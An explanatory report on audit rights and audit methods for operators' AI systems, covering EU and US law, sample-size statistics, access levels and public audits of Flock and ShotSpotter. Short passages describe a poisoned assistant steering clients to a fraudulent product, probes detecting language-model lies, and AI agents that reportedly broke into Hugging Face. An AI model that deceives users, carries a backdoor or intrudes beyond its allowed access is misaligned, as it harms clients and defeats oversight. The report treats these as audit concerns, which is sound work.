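The AI Act covers how well a system works more than the GDPR does, but it gives customers documents and leaves inspections to regulators. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Okoro and Radeljić point out that fraud detection is not high-risk just because a bank uses it. They add that a credit score produced in Lagos or Nairobi may fall under the Act if a European lender relies on it, so moving the computers abroad does not necessarily avoid these duties.

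An operator that builds a credit tool and sells it under its own name is normally the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. A company can also become the provider of somebody else's system if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of the Act with its amendments marked.

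| Who must supply it | Who receives it | What they receive | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Companies that build systems on the model | Documentation of its capabilities and limits | Since August 2025, or from August 2027 for older models |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The deployer | Instructions for use | From December 2027 |
| Supplier of a model or other component | Provider of the high-risk system | Information, technical access and help, as set out in a written agreement | From December 2027 |
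| Company whose system another company has made high-risk | The new provider | Technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing | From December 2027 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Regulators | Documentation and logs, on a reasoned request | From December 2027 |

The December 2027 dates apply to uses such as hiring and credit. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028.

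#### What a customer will receive

The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A bank could learn from them that a credit tool is less accurate for self-employed applicants. But the figures would come from the provider, and the Act gives the bank no right to inspect the tests behind them.

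Even this limited access would help some customers considerably. Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, used a vendor's software, TalentClue, to search for candidates for job vacancies. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of five years of the agency's records. Neither the agency nor the auditors had access to TalentClue's matching method, the weights it gave to different signals or any fairness tests. If such software counts as a high-risk AI system, the new rules would entitle the agency to accuracy figures and known limitations, but not to the weights.

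#### What suppliers must give the provider

Since August 2025, the law has required developers of new general-purpose models to give operators that build on those models documentation covering matters such as intended tasks, capabilities and limitations, and the type and origin of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt. An operator's customer, such as a bank, gets the documents only if the operator may pass them on and agrees to do so.

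From December 2027, a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers must also have a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The provider and supplier negotiate the details themselves, so a small provider may still get less than a large one.

The July 2026 amendment to the Act (on EUR-Lex) made these duties easier to enforce. Companies that breach them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher. The amendment also listed what a company must provide when somebody else turns its system into a high-risk one, including known failure modes and access for testing and validation.

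A developer can avoid that last duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. For example, a developer that does not want to support credit scoring could prohibit that use in its terms, and an operator that ignored the prohibition would have to meet the Act's requirements without the developer's help. Where the duty does apply, trade secrets remain protected.

#### Who keeps the logs

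Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers must each keep the automatically generated logs under their own control, normally for at least six months, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains. When a vendor runs the system on computers it owns or rents, it controls most of the logs, and a customer such as a bank may have none to keep.

Regulators can request the provider's logs, but the Act does not give the customer the same right. A bank that wants a copy of the logs has to secure that right in the contract, and it should ask for a longer retention period if applicants can complain after more than six months.

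#### What regulators can inspect

Regulators can examine a high-risk system's documentation, logs, and training and test data. They can demand the source code only when they need it to assess compliance and tests have proved insufficient. For AI that banks use in their financial services, the regulator is normally the national financial supervisor.

If the same company developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises that company instead, with some exceptions. Under the amendment, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. They can also require access to the AI system and an explanation of it, and can bring in independent experts.

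A bank can complain to a regulator but cannot use these powers itself. It also may not learn everything an inspector finds, because regulators must protect confidential information. The AI Office must publish its decisions on whether a company broke the rules, including their main content, but a decision may come long after the bank needed an answer.

#### What is in force now

The amendment left the rest of the timetable largely unchanged. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendment did not suspend the bans on certain AI practices or the duties on general-purpose models, and most transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the high-risk rules for some uses, including credit assessment, moved from that date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The delay also covers the fundamental rights impact assessment that *Regulation 2024/1689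 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires deployers to carry out before using AI to evaluate creditworthiness.

Some customers may wait much longer. The high-risk rules will apply to a system on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later unchanged copies of the same type and model. An operator could launch a credit tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged to a bank in 2029, and the bank would still have no right under the Act to instructions for use.

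Operators that regularly rebuild their AI will probably lose this exemption fairly soon, though it is not always clear which changes are significant enough to end it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed.

### Voluntary clauses and American rules

Public bodies in the EU can ask for more than the AI Act requires by using model contract clauses, which a network of public buyers developed with the European Commission's support. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. Under the full version, the supplier must cooperate with audits by the public body or its auditor and help explain individual results to the people affected. The clauses apply only once both sides sign them, so a city may still hire a supplier that refuses an audit clause.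 A bank cannot lawfully do so for a critical function.

The AI Office may also publish voluntary terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. These would mainly help operators that are too small to negotiate their own terms with a developer.

American bank regulators have their own access to vendors under legislation, but they address the terms of banks' contracts with vendors through guidance, which does not have the force of law. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with outside companies. It listed the right to audit among the terms that banks typically consider when negotiating a contract, along with access to independent reports and conditions on subcontracting. The regulators recognised that a bank may lack the bargaining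 power to get the terms it wants, and advised banks in that position to understand the resulting risks and consider alternatives, such as negotiating together with other banks.

An American bank can therefore sign a contract without an audit right if it can justify the risk to its examiners, while an EU bank can't do so for a critical function. American regulators have stronger access than the banks do. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can examine many services that outside companies perform for a bank as if the bank were performing them itself, and, as in Europe, the examiners decide what to look for.

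New American state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, regulate the developers of those models. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of these requirements by itself gives an operator's customers audit access to its system. An auditor could approve a developer's safety practices without seeing the credit tool that an operator has built on the developer's model.

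### One bank and its credit tool

Suppose a bank in the EU pays an operator to assess consumer loan applications with a tool the operator built on a language model. The operator rents the model through a hosting platform and processes applicants' data only on the bank's instructions. The bank treats its lending decisions as a critical function.

| Law or guidance | What the bank may inspect or demand | What others may inspect |
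|---|---|---|
| DORA | The operator's premises, systems, records and performance, and subcontractors that underpin the service | The bank's financial supervisor has the same access, and EU overseers inspect designated cloud companies |
| GDPR, Article 28 | How the operator handles applicants' data | A data protection authority can inspect data, premises and equipment |
| AI Act, duties in force now | Nothing about the credit tool | The operator receives the developer's documentation, and the AI Office can evaluate the model |
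| AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Instructions for use and any logs the bank controls, but no inspection | A regulator, normally the financial supervisor, can examine documentation, logs and data, and source code if necessary |
| EU model clauses | Only what the operator agrees to | Nothing |
| US bank guidance | Nothing, because the bank is not American; an American bank would depend on its contract | American regulators can examine many services that the operator performs for American banks |
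| Illinois's frontier AI law | Nothing | From 2028, an independent auditor checks the developer, if it is large enough to be covered |

The bank notices that the tool recommends refusing 30 per cent of applicants over 60, but only 20 per cent of younger applicants with similar finances. Under the GDPR, the bank can ask the operator whether it uses applicants' ages as instructed. The answer may not explain the difference, because age could also affect the result indirectly, for example through the length of an applicant's credit history or through pension income.

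DORA gives the bank the right to send an auditor to test the system. The auditor could submit 500 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age, then another 500 pairs that differ only in whether the income is a pension or a salary of the same size. If results differ within pairs in the second test but not the first, the operator probably needs to change how the tool treats pensions.

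A landlord that used the same operator to check its tenants' finances would have the same rights under Article 28 but none under DORA, so it would need the operator's agreement to run those 500 pairs.

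## How much can an auditor find with the access granted?

The landlord could use 500 pairs of invented applications to find out whether the operator's tool treats two kinds of tenant differently. The landlord would need other kinds of access to find out why, or whether the operator's staff correct the tool's mistakes before anyone loses a flat.

Suppose an insurer suspects that its operator's system refuses valid claims from patients over 80 more often than valid claims from younger patients. The suspicion is correct, but the auditor does not yet know this, the refusal rates or the cause. The system refuses 12 per cent of the older patients' valid claims and 10 per cent of the younger patients'. To save on computing, the operator set its software to send the model only the first 30 pages of each patient's file. Older patients have longer files, so the evidence for their treatment is more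 often on a page the model never receives.

### Documents and decision records

An auditor usually gets documents first, such as the system's manual, the operator's policies and the results of the operator's own tests. These show what the operator intended and what it checked. If the operator never compared refusals by age, that is a useful finding. But the manual's author may have believed that the model receives the whole file, and a technical document that mentions the model's 30-page limit probably won't mention older patients.

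Decision records and logs cover what happened to real patients. With a complete set, the auditor can compare refusal rates by age without sampling. But older patients might submit more claims that fail the criteria, so independent clinicians still have to reread files to find out which refusals were wrong. Whether the auditor finds the cause depends on what the operator logged. The auditor could see the page limit in a log of full prompts, where long files would all stop at page 30, but not in a log of results.

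*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The text assembled for the model is some of the shortest-lived evidence, because it usually vanishes with the request unless someone logs it. The model's parameters and training data last much longer and can often explain more, but the developer normally keeps them.

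The audit of Barcelona's public employment agency by Galdón-Clavell is a good test of what records can reveal on their own. It covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that could be chance. An auditor who looked only at the final result would have found no problem. The shortlists were less even:

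| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Under an American benchmark for hiring, a ratio below 0.80 between two groups' selection rates suggests that the process disadvantages the group with the lower rate. An insurer should not apply this benchmark to approval rates, because it can miss large differences in refusals. If an insurer refused 25 per cent of older patients' claims and 10 per cent of everyone else's, the approval rates would be 75 and 90 per cent. Their ratio of 0.83 would pass, although older patients' claims were refused two and a half times as often.

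Half a million records were not enough to identify the cause of the gaps. The agency had not recorded which search words its staff used, whether they filtered candidates by sex or age (the software allowed both), or whom the software left out of the results. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience. The gaps could have come from the candidates, the vendor's software or the agency's own staff, and more records of the same kind would not have shown which.

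### Testing the system from outside

With black-box access, the auditor can send invented claims to the model and change one detail at a time. This can show whether the patient's age by itself changes the result, which records rarely can. In the example, the auditor might write 400 ten-page files, submit each one for a patient aged 60 and again for a patient aged 85, and get the same answer both times. The model does ignore age, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the system treats older patients fairly.

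The test missed the fault because it queried the model through an ordinary account, without the operator's software. Queries to the live configuration, the system exactly as it handles real claims, include the operator's instructions, filters and page limit. But they work only if the invented files resemble real ones. An auditor who put the same evidence on page 10 of one file and page 45 of another would expose the page limit within a few dozen such pairs. A secure review room can also provide this access, if the operator proves that the room's version is the one in daily use.

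Testing the live system with invented claims shows what staff do with its recommendations only if those claims also go through human review. An operator that recognises the test claims can handle them more carefully than usual. The insurer can make them harder to recognise by adding invented members to its own records and sending their claims through the normal channel, mixed with real ones.

### Inside the model and the company

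Researchers call access to a model's parameters and intermediate calculations white-box access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) separates this from "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and internal test results; an auditor can have either kind without the other.

White-box access can help an auditor find out whether a model relies on age, or on something closely related to it, in ways that a limited set of test claims did not trigger. It would not help an auditor find the page limit, because the model correctly assesses the pages it receives. An operator that rents a closed model has no internals to show an auditor. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this position "grey-box" because the operator has the logs, prompts and settings, but not the model.

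Staff interviews can be the quickest way to find the cause of a problem. An engineer may remember setting the limit when computing costs rose, and a clinician may mention that the review screen shows the model's summary instead of the file. Interviews also reveal whether people follow the written policy. But nobody can say from memory whether the system refuses 10 or 12 per cent of a group's valid claims, and staff may be guarded if their manager chose them. The auditor should pick the interviewees and treat what they say as leads to test.

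Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to compare what different investigators could conclude. An AI assistant at a financial firm, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm can establish that its safety checks ran as configured and that a suspicious entry in its document store does not by itself explain the behaviour. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why, and the developer has already updated the model.

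### How many claims does the auditor need?

Finding an error takes far fewer cases than comparing two groups. If a system gets 1 per cent of claims wrong, a random sample of 299 claims has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error, because the chance that it contains none is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. At a 5 per cent error rate, 59 claims are enough.

An auditor who finds no errors in 299 random claims can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. One error in the sample proves that the system makes mistakes, but the auditor can infer little from it about how many there are, and nothing about whether older patients are affected more often.

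To compare refusal rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the auditor needs about this many claims in each group:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the groups' true rates are the same (5 per cent significance). The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80 per cent power).

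| Refusal rates in the two groups | Claims needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | About 14,700 |

The insurer suspects a two-point difference, so it needs about 3,800 valid claims from each group. If the operator handles 10,000 claims a month and 5 per cent come from patients over 80, collecting that many from the older group will take at least eight months.

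Checking which claims were valid is also expensive. If 80 per cent are valid, clinicians have to reread about 9,500 files to find 7,600 valid ones. At the $150 per file assumed earlier for rereading WISeR refusals, that would cost more than $1.4 million. Comparing raw refusal rates costs almost nothing with complete records, so it makes sense to do that first and pay for rereading only if the rates differ or there is another reason for suspicion. Equal raw rates don't prove fairness, because a larger share of one group's claims may be valid.

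Matched pairs need much less data because the auditor compares each invented file with a near-identical one. If a change turned 2 in every 100 approvals into refusals and never did the opposite, about 400 pairs of approvable files would give roughly the same 80 per cent chance of detecting it. But the auditor has to know what to change. Pairs that differ only in age would not reveal the page limit, however many there were, so it helps to read the logs and talk to the engineers before designing the test. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to run some pairs several times.

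#### When the operator chooses the sample

All these figures assume that every claim is equally likely to be selected. Suppose 100 of an operator's 10,000 decisions were wrong, and the auditor asks for 299 files. If the operator sends files that its senior clinician has already rechecked and corrected, the auditor may find no errors.

An operator can distort the sample without being dishonest. It might send shorter files because they are easier to export, and so leave out most of the patients affected by the page limit. If its selection makes wrong decisions half as likely to be included, the chance of seeing at least one among 299 files falls from 95 to 78 per cent. A larger sample chosen the same way would make the auditor's estimate more precise but would not remove the distortion.

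The auditor should get a list of every claim, compare it with the insurer's count of decision letters, and draw the sample at random after the decisions are final. The operator should then supply exactly those files. If 20 of the 299 sampled files are missing, the auditor should report them separately instead of accepting replacements, since files may be missing for the same reason the decisions were wrong.

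### When more data can replace access

Operators often refuse deeper access to protect trade secrets, so it matters whether an auditor can make do with more test cases instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this trade-off. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

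At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical score behind the answer or, for language models, the probability the model assigned to each word in it. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
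|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
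| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | More queries and larger probes | More access | Access to one hidden layer |

For estimating the fairness gap, more data largely made up for missing access. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. With 100 queries and a large probe, the answers alone gave an accurate estimate. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average answers, which the auditor can see without further access.

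Those 100 queries cannot replace the 3,800 claims in each group. The researchers had trained the probes on 1,155 similar models whose gaps they already knew, and the classifiers used only five pieces of information about each invented person. The study also measured the gap in all predictions, whether or not they were correct. It supports the insurer's choice to spend money on more test claims before pressing for access to the model's internals, but it does not show how many claims are enough.

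When the probes had access only to the model's yes-or-no output, they did no better than guessing at catching falsified answers, however much data they had. They scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the one nearest the input 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the results little.

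An operator could falsify a test by running a cleaner file than the one the auditor submitted. Since the insurer will rarely get access to the model's hidden layers, its best protection is probably to disguise the test claims and check the answers against the full log.

Lie detection fell in between. The probes scored 0.92 on the same scale with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, so 30 times as much data almost made up for the missing access. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer they scored 0.98, and further layers added very little. For Mistral, one of the four models, more data could fully replace the hidden layers.

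But the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies extra data or access made the results worse. An auditor who buys a lie detector should therefore ask what it was trained on before paying for the access it needs.

### Faults between the parts

The page limit is a fault in how the insurer's archive and the model work together. Separate audits of the two would find nothing wrong, because the archive holds complete files and the model correctly assesses whatever it receives.

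Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and selected 58 publications on audits that look beyond the model. A quarter of these discussed outside vendors, who helped supply the audit trail but did not lead the audit. In one case, an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's dependence on outside partners for training data and models limited what it and its auditors could examine.

Nearly two thirds of the 58 publications proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Some measured only the model and presented the result as the performance of the whole system. Developers rarely worked with the companies that build on their models to trace a problem across both. Only six publications checked whether the connections between parts were compatible, and five checked whether a process had everything it needed to work. The latter check is the most likely to find missing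 pages.

The reviewers searched for literature in November 2024, so they missed the two years of fast-growing research since then. They also counted academic publications more thoroughly than commercial audits, which companies often keep private, so their figures are a better guide to what researchers have studied than to how often operators cooperate.

### When the model changes

If the operator raises the page limit to 100 and switches to a newer model at the same time, the original fault may disappear. But the new model might be worse at reading handwritten notes, which older patients may have more of, and the earlier audit would provide no evidence about whether it is.

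Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that comprehensive audits can take several months, and companies may want to update their models in the meantime. An earlier method required the updated model to give the same answers on the audit's test cases, but that prevented almost any meaningful change. Ajarra and Basu instead have the company disclose the range of models it might switch to, and the auditor works out which would have the same fairness gap as the current one. This could let the company make agreed updates without a new audit each time, but only for the properties the auditor measured, and only if the company can say in advance what it might change.

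A simpler method is to run the old and new versions on the same claims. Ceross and Zhu (2026) found in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that even this comparison can mislead. Auditors often measure the size of a gap while ignoring which group does worse, so chance differences in either direction count as a gap. In one example, the old model treats both groups identically and the new one has a five-point gap. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the auditor would on average measure a two-point gap in the old model, and so report that the gap had grown by only three points. Repeating the audit ten times and averaging the results would not correct this.

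The error can reverse the conclusion. In one simulated audit, chosen as an illustration, the estimate showed the gap narrowing by 1.9 points after an update that had actually widened it by 2.1 points. A statistical method that gives more definite answers is not necessarily better. In 2,000 simulated audits, switching to such a method raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43.

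The insurer can avoid part of this problem because it already suspects which group is worse off. It can always subtract the younger patients' refusal rate from the older patients' and keep any minus sign, so that chance differences tend to cancel out. It should also look at each rate separately, because the gap can close when the system starts refusing more valid claims from younger patients.

To compare the two versions, an auditor needs access to both before the old one disappears. The GSA clause gives American agencies notice of model changes, but a private insurer has to negotiate for it. The notice should also cover changes to the operator's settings, since a setting such as the page limit would do as much damage as a bad model.

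Results can shift even without a known update. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to close the gap. Shortlisting rates also fell by about half over those years, perhaps because more people applied for each vacancy. Regular checks of real decisions would catch changes like these, which a rule requiring a new audit only after an update would miss.

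### What operators can take from frontier AI auditing

The most detailed plan for deeper audits concerns developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safety policies | $300,000 to $600,000 |
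| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to internals, decision records and staff | Careless practice and selectively reported test results | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; all models, and any process or relevant employee | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Several million dollars a year |

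In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Actual access can fall short of even the lowest level. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

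The proposal leaves out companies that only use or integrate other companies' models, but much of it would suit an operator. Its most useful idea is that every audit report should state how much the auditor had to take on trust. An insurer could then distinguish "the operator told us it sends the whole file" from "we checked 299 randomly chosen prompts".

Several other parts carry over with little change:

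- The auditor verifies that the tested version and settings match those in daily use.
- The report lists the conditions on which its conclusions depend, and the conclusions lapse when one of them changes materially.
- The auditor chooses the measures and keeps the test cases private, and the company agrees not to train on them.
- If the company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion.
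- Slow-changing matters such as management get a periodic review, while automated tests run continuously on the system's behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against auditing only a company's best-behaved system. An operator may run one configuration for its largest customer and a cheaper one, with a lower page limit, for everyone else. A small insurer that relies on the large customer's audit would learn nothing about how the cheaper configuration works for its own patients.

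Other parts concern only developers. Auditors would account for a developer's computing power to detect training runs it had not disclosed, inspect its training data, check how it protects its models from theft, and test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. An operator that uses a rented model to read medical files has no large training runs to disclose. The costs do not apply to operators either, since an insurer would learn more about wrong refusals by rereading 400 files for $60,000 than from a $300,000 test of a model's dangerous abilities.

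Under the proposal, an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. That requirement is reasonable for risks that come from the model itself, such as a hidden tendency to mislead users, but it is too strict for the insurer's question. Clinicians can establish that the operator refused valid claims by rereading the files, and the insurer can have those refusals reversed, whether or not anyone has audited the developer.

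## Are audit rights used, and what have audits found?

An insurer's clinicians can review refused claims only if somebody asks the operator for the files. Most private audits are not published, but several checks of systems in daily use are public. They cover Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras, the ShotSpotter gunshot detector and the hiring tools that New York City regulates.

### Who searched Flock's cameras

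Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs cameras that photograph passing vehicles and use machine learning to read their plates. Police can look up where a car has been. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026), Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. A police force that buys the service can let other forces search its cameras, so it has to oversee outsiders as well as its own officers.

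Flock logs the searches. Customers can see their own officers' searches and, in a separate network log, other agencies' searches of their cameras. The network log includes the agency, the time, the number of cameras searched, the stated reason and a case number, according to *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide on the campaign site Have I Been Flocked.

#### Illinois and Washington State

Illinois restricts outside agencies' use of its license plate data in immigration and abortion cases. In mid-2025 the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered the license plate reader company Flock to block such searches. Two months later his office audited a sample of 12 police agencies and found that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had access to Illinois cameras. According to his office's statement, published by Citizen Newspaper Group as *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader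 Company in Violation of State Law*, Flock's leadership had not known about this access. A customer that had only asked Flock who had access might have received an honest but wrong answer.

Flock paused its pilot projects with CBP and other federal agencies nationwide. Company officials admitted that their compliance rules had been too weak but disagreed with Giannoulias's legal conclusions, Adams (2025) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Flock's chief legal officer blamed a communication error, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. The Chicago suburbs of Evanston and Oak Park ended their contracts with Flock.

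Flock Safety began its own review in May 2025 and cut off 47 agencies' access to Illinois data. Each agency had promised to follow Illinois law but then ran several searches for reasons the law forbids. Flock could identify these agencies only because their officers had entered the real reasons for their searches.

An audit can also find that the customer itself gave an outside agency access. A week after the Flock announcement, Giannoulias's office reported that police in the village of Forest Park had given CBP access to their cameras through a system from another supplier, Motorola Solutions, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

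Researchers at the University of Washington (2025) found that at least eight police agencies in Washington State appeared to have turned on data sharing with the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP. From May to August 2025, the Border Patrol apparently also had access to data from at least ten agencies that had not explicitly authorised any sharing. Those agencies could not have discovered this by checking which partners they had approved.

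#### What Flock removed from the log

On 11 December 2025, Flock removed officers' names and the plates they had searched for from the network log, according to a police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. In an email quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (2026), Flock executive Chris Colwell told customers that Flock would also remove the reasons officers had typed in. He wrote that the aim was to protect active investigations and officers' safety.

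This concern is reasonable, because journalists and campaigners can often get the logs under public-records law, and a suspect might learn from them that the police were looking for him. But customers also lost evidence. If an officer in another state used a city's cameras to follow a former partner, the city could no longer find the officer's name or the partner's plate in its network log and would have to ask the officer's department.

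Colwell writes in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* that officers now have to choose an offence from a menu before they search, and that Flock blocks searches containing certain keywords. The menu makes searches easier to count, but it also makes a forbidden search harder to spot, since an officer can pick "robbery" for an unrelated search.

In its reply, the police department described the December change as Flock's update, not the department's. A customer would have a defence against this kind of change if its contract listed the fields in the log, but may have none if the contract promises only access to "the logs".

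#### Local reviews in 2026

After several dozen police officers in Georgia lost their jobs or were arrested over alleged misuse of Flock, Atlanta's mayor ordered an audit of the city's own officers. The police flagged about 79 of 115,578 searches (0.07 per cent) for further review, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (2026). The city stressed that a flag did not mean an officer had broken a rule, and the police chief expected to finish investigating within 60 days. The department also began monthly audits.

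An officer who entered a false but plausible reason for a search would probably not be flagged. This is a bigger weakness than sampling error, which is small with so many searches. The department could test for false reasons by comparing 299 randomly chosen searches with their case files. If 1 per cent of searches were improper, it could be fairly sure of catching at least one.

Outside searches are harder to review because there can be so many. Police searched the data of Kansas City, Kansas, almost 1.1 million times, according to KCUR's *Flock data from Kansas City, Kansas, got searched 1 million times* (2026). Forces in Houston and Dallas and the California Highway Patrol made 198,000 of those searches. KCUR gives the period as six months in its headline and 30 days in the article, with dates two months apart, so the monthly rate is uncertain. At ten seconds per search, one person working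 full time would need about a year and a half to review them all.

Some nearby cities limited access instead. Lee's Summit, Missouri, now requires a written agreement before any outside agency can search its 55 cameras, and Parkville temporarily switched off all 14 of its cameras.

Chicago has no contract with Flock, but its police ran more than 23,000 searches of Flock camera data between May and July 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago police accessed Flock camera data despite no city contract* (2026). Reporters learned this from logs they obtained after months of requests. Officers can search cameras that private owners or other police forces have agreed to share. Because the city is not a customer, it has no contractual audit right, and Fox 32 reported that no local rules covered the searches.

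#### Flock's changes in August 2026

In August, Flock announced that it would require a case code for every search and let customers choose the kinds of investigation for which outsiders may search their data. It also began recommending that police keep plate data for seven days instead of 30, though existing customers can keep their current settings. All customers must use Flock's tool for detecting abnormal searches by the end of 2026, and the company will suspend flagged users during a review, according to The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse*.

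Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argued that the company's logging of every search had helped to fight abuse (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Illinois and Chicago findings support him on the value of logs. But if customers rely on Flock's tool, Flock will decide which searches look abnormal, so customers will still need the full log to check what the tool missed.

The changes did not satisfy everyone. The American Civil Liberties Union recommended keeping data for only 48 hours, according to The Spokesman-Review. The campaign group DeFlock counted more than 50 communities or agencies that had cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras since the start of the year.

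These reviews covered who searched the data and why, but did not measure how often the cameras misread a plate. Wrong plate information has contributed to wrongful stops and arrests. Flock Safety responds that an alert is only a lead that an officer should confirm. To find the error rate, an auditor would have to compare a random sample of photographs with what the software read.

### How ShotSpotter met a target that ignored false alarms

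New York City's auditors checked how often ShotSpotter's alerts were right. The company, now called SoundThinking, uses more than 2,000 acoustic sensors in the city to listen for gunfire. Software classifies each noise, and a company employee reviews it, usually within a minute. If it sounds like a gunshot, the company alerts the police.

The city's Comptroller audited the arrangement under the city charter, so his right to do so did not depend on the contract. His staff compared the company's performance reports with police records and interviewed employees of both. The results for June 2023 come from New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024:

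| What the police concluded at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed, for lack of evidence | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

In the eight months the auditors examined, police confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of ShotSpotter's alerts each month. The auditors had chosen one of those months because ShotSpotter performed worst in it, and they cautioned that the results could not be projected to other periods. In June 2023, police spent about 427 hours investigating alerts they did not confirm.

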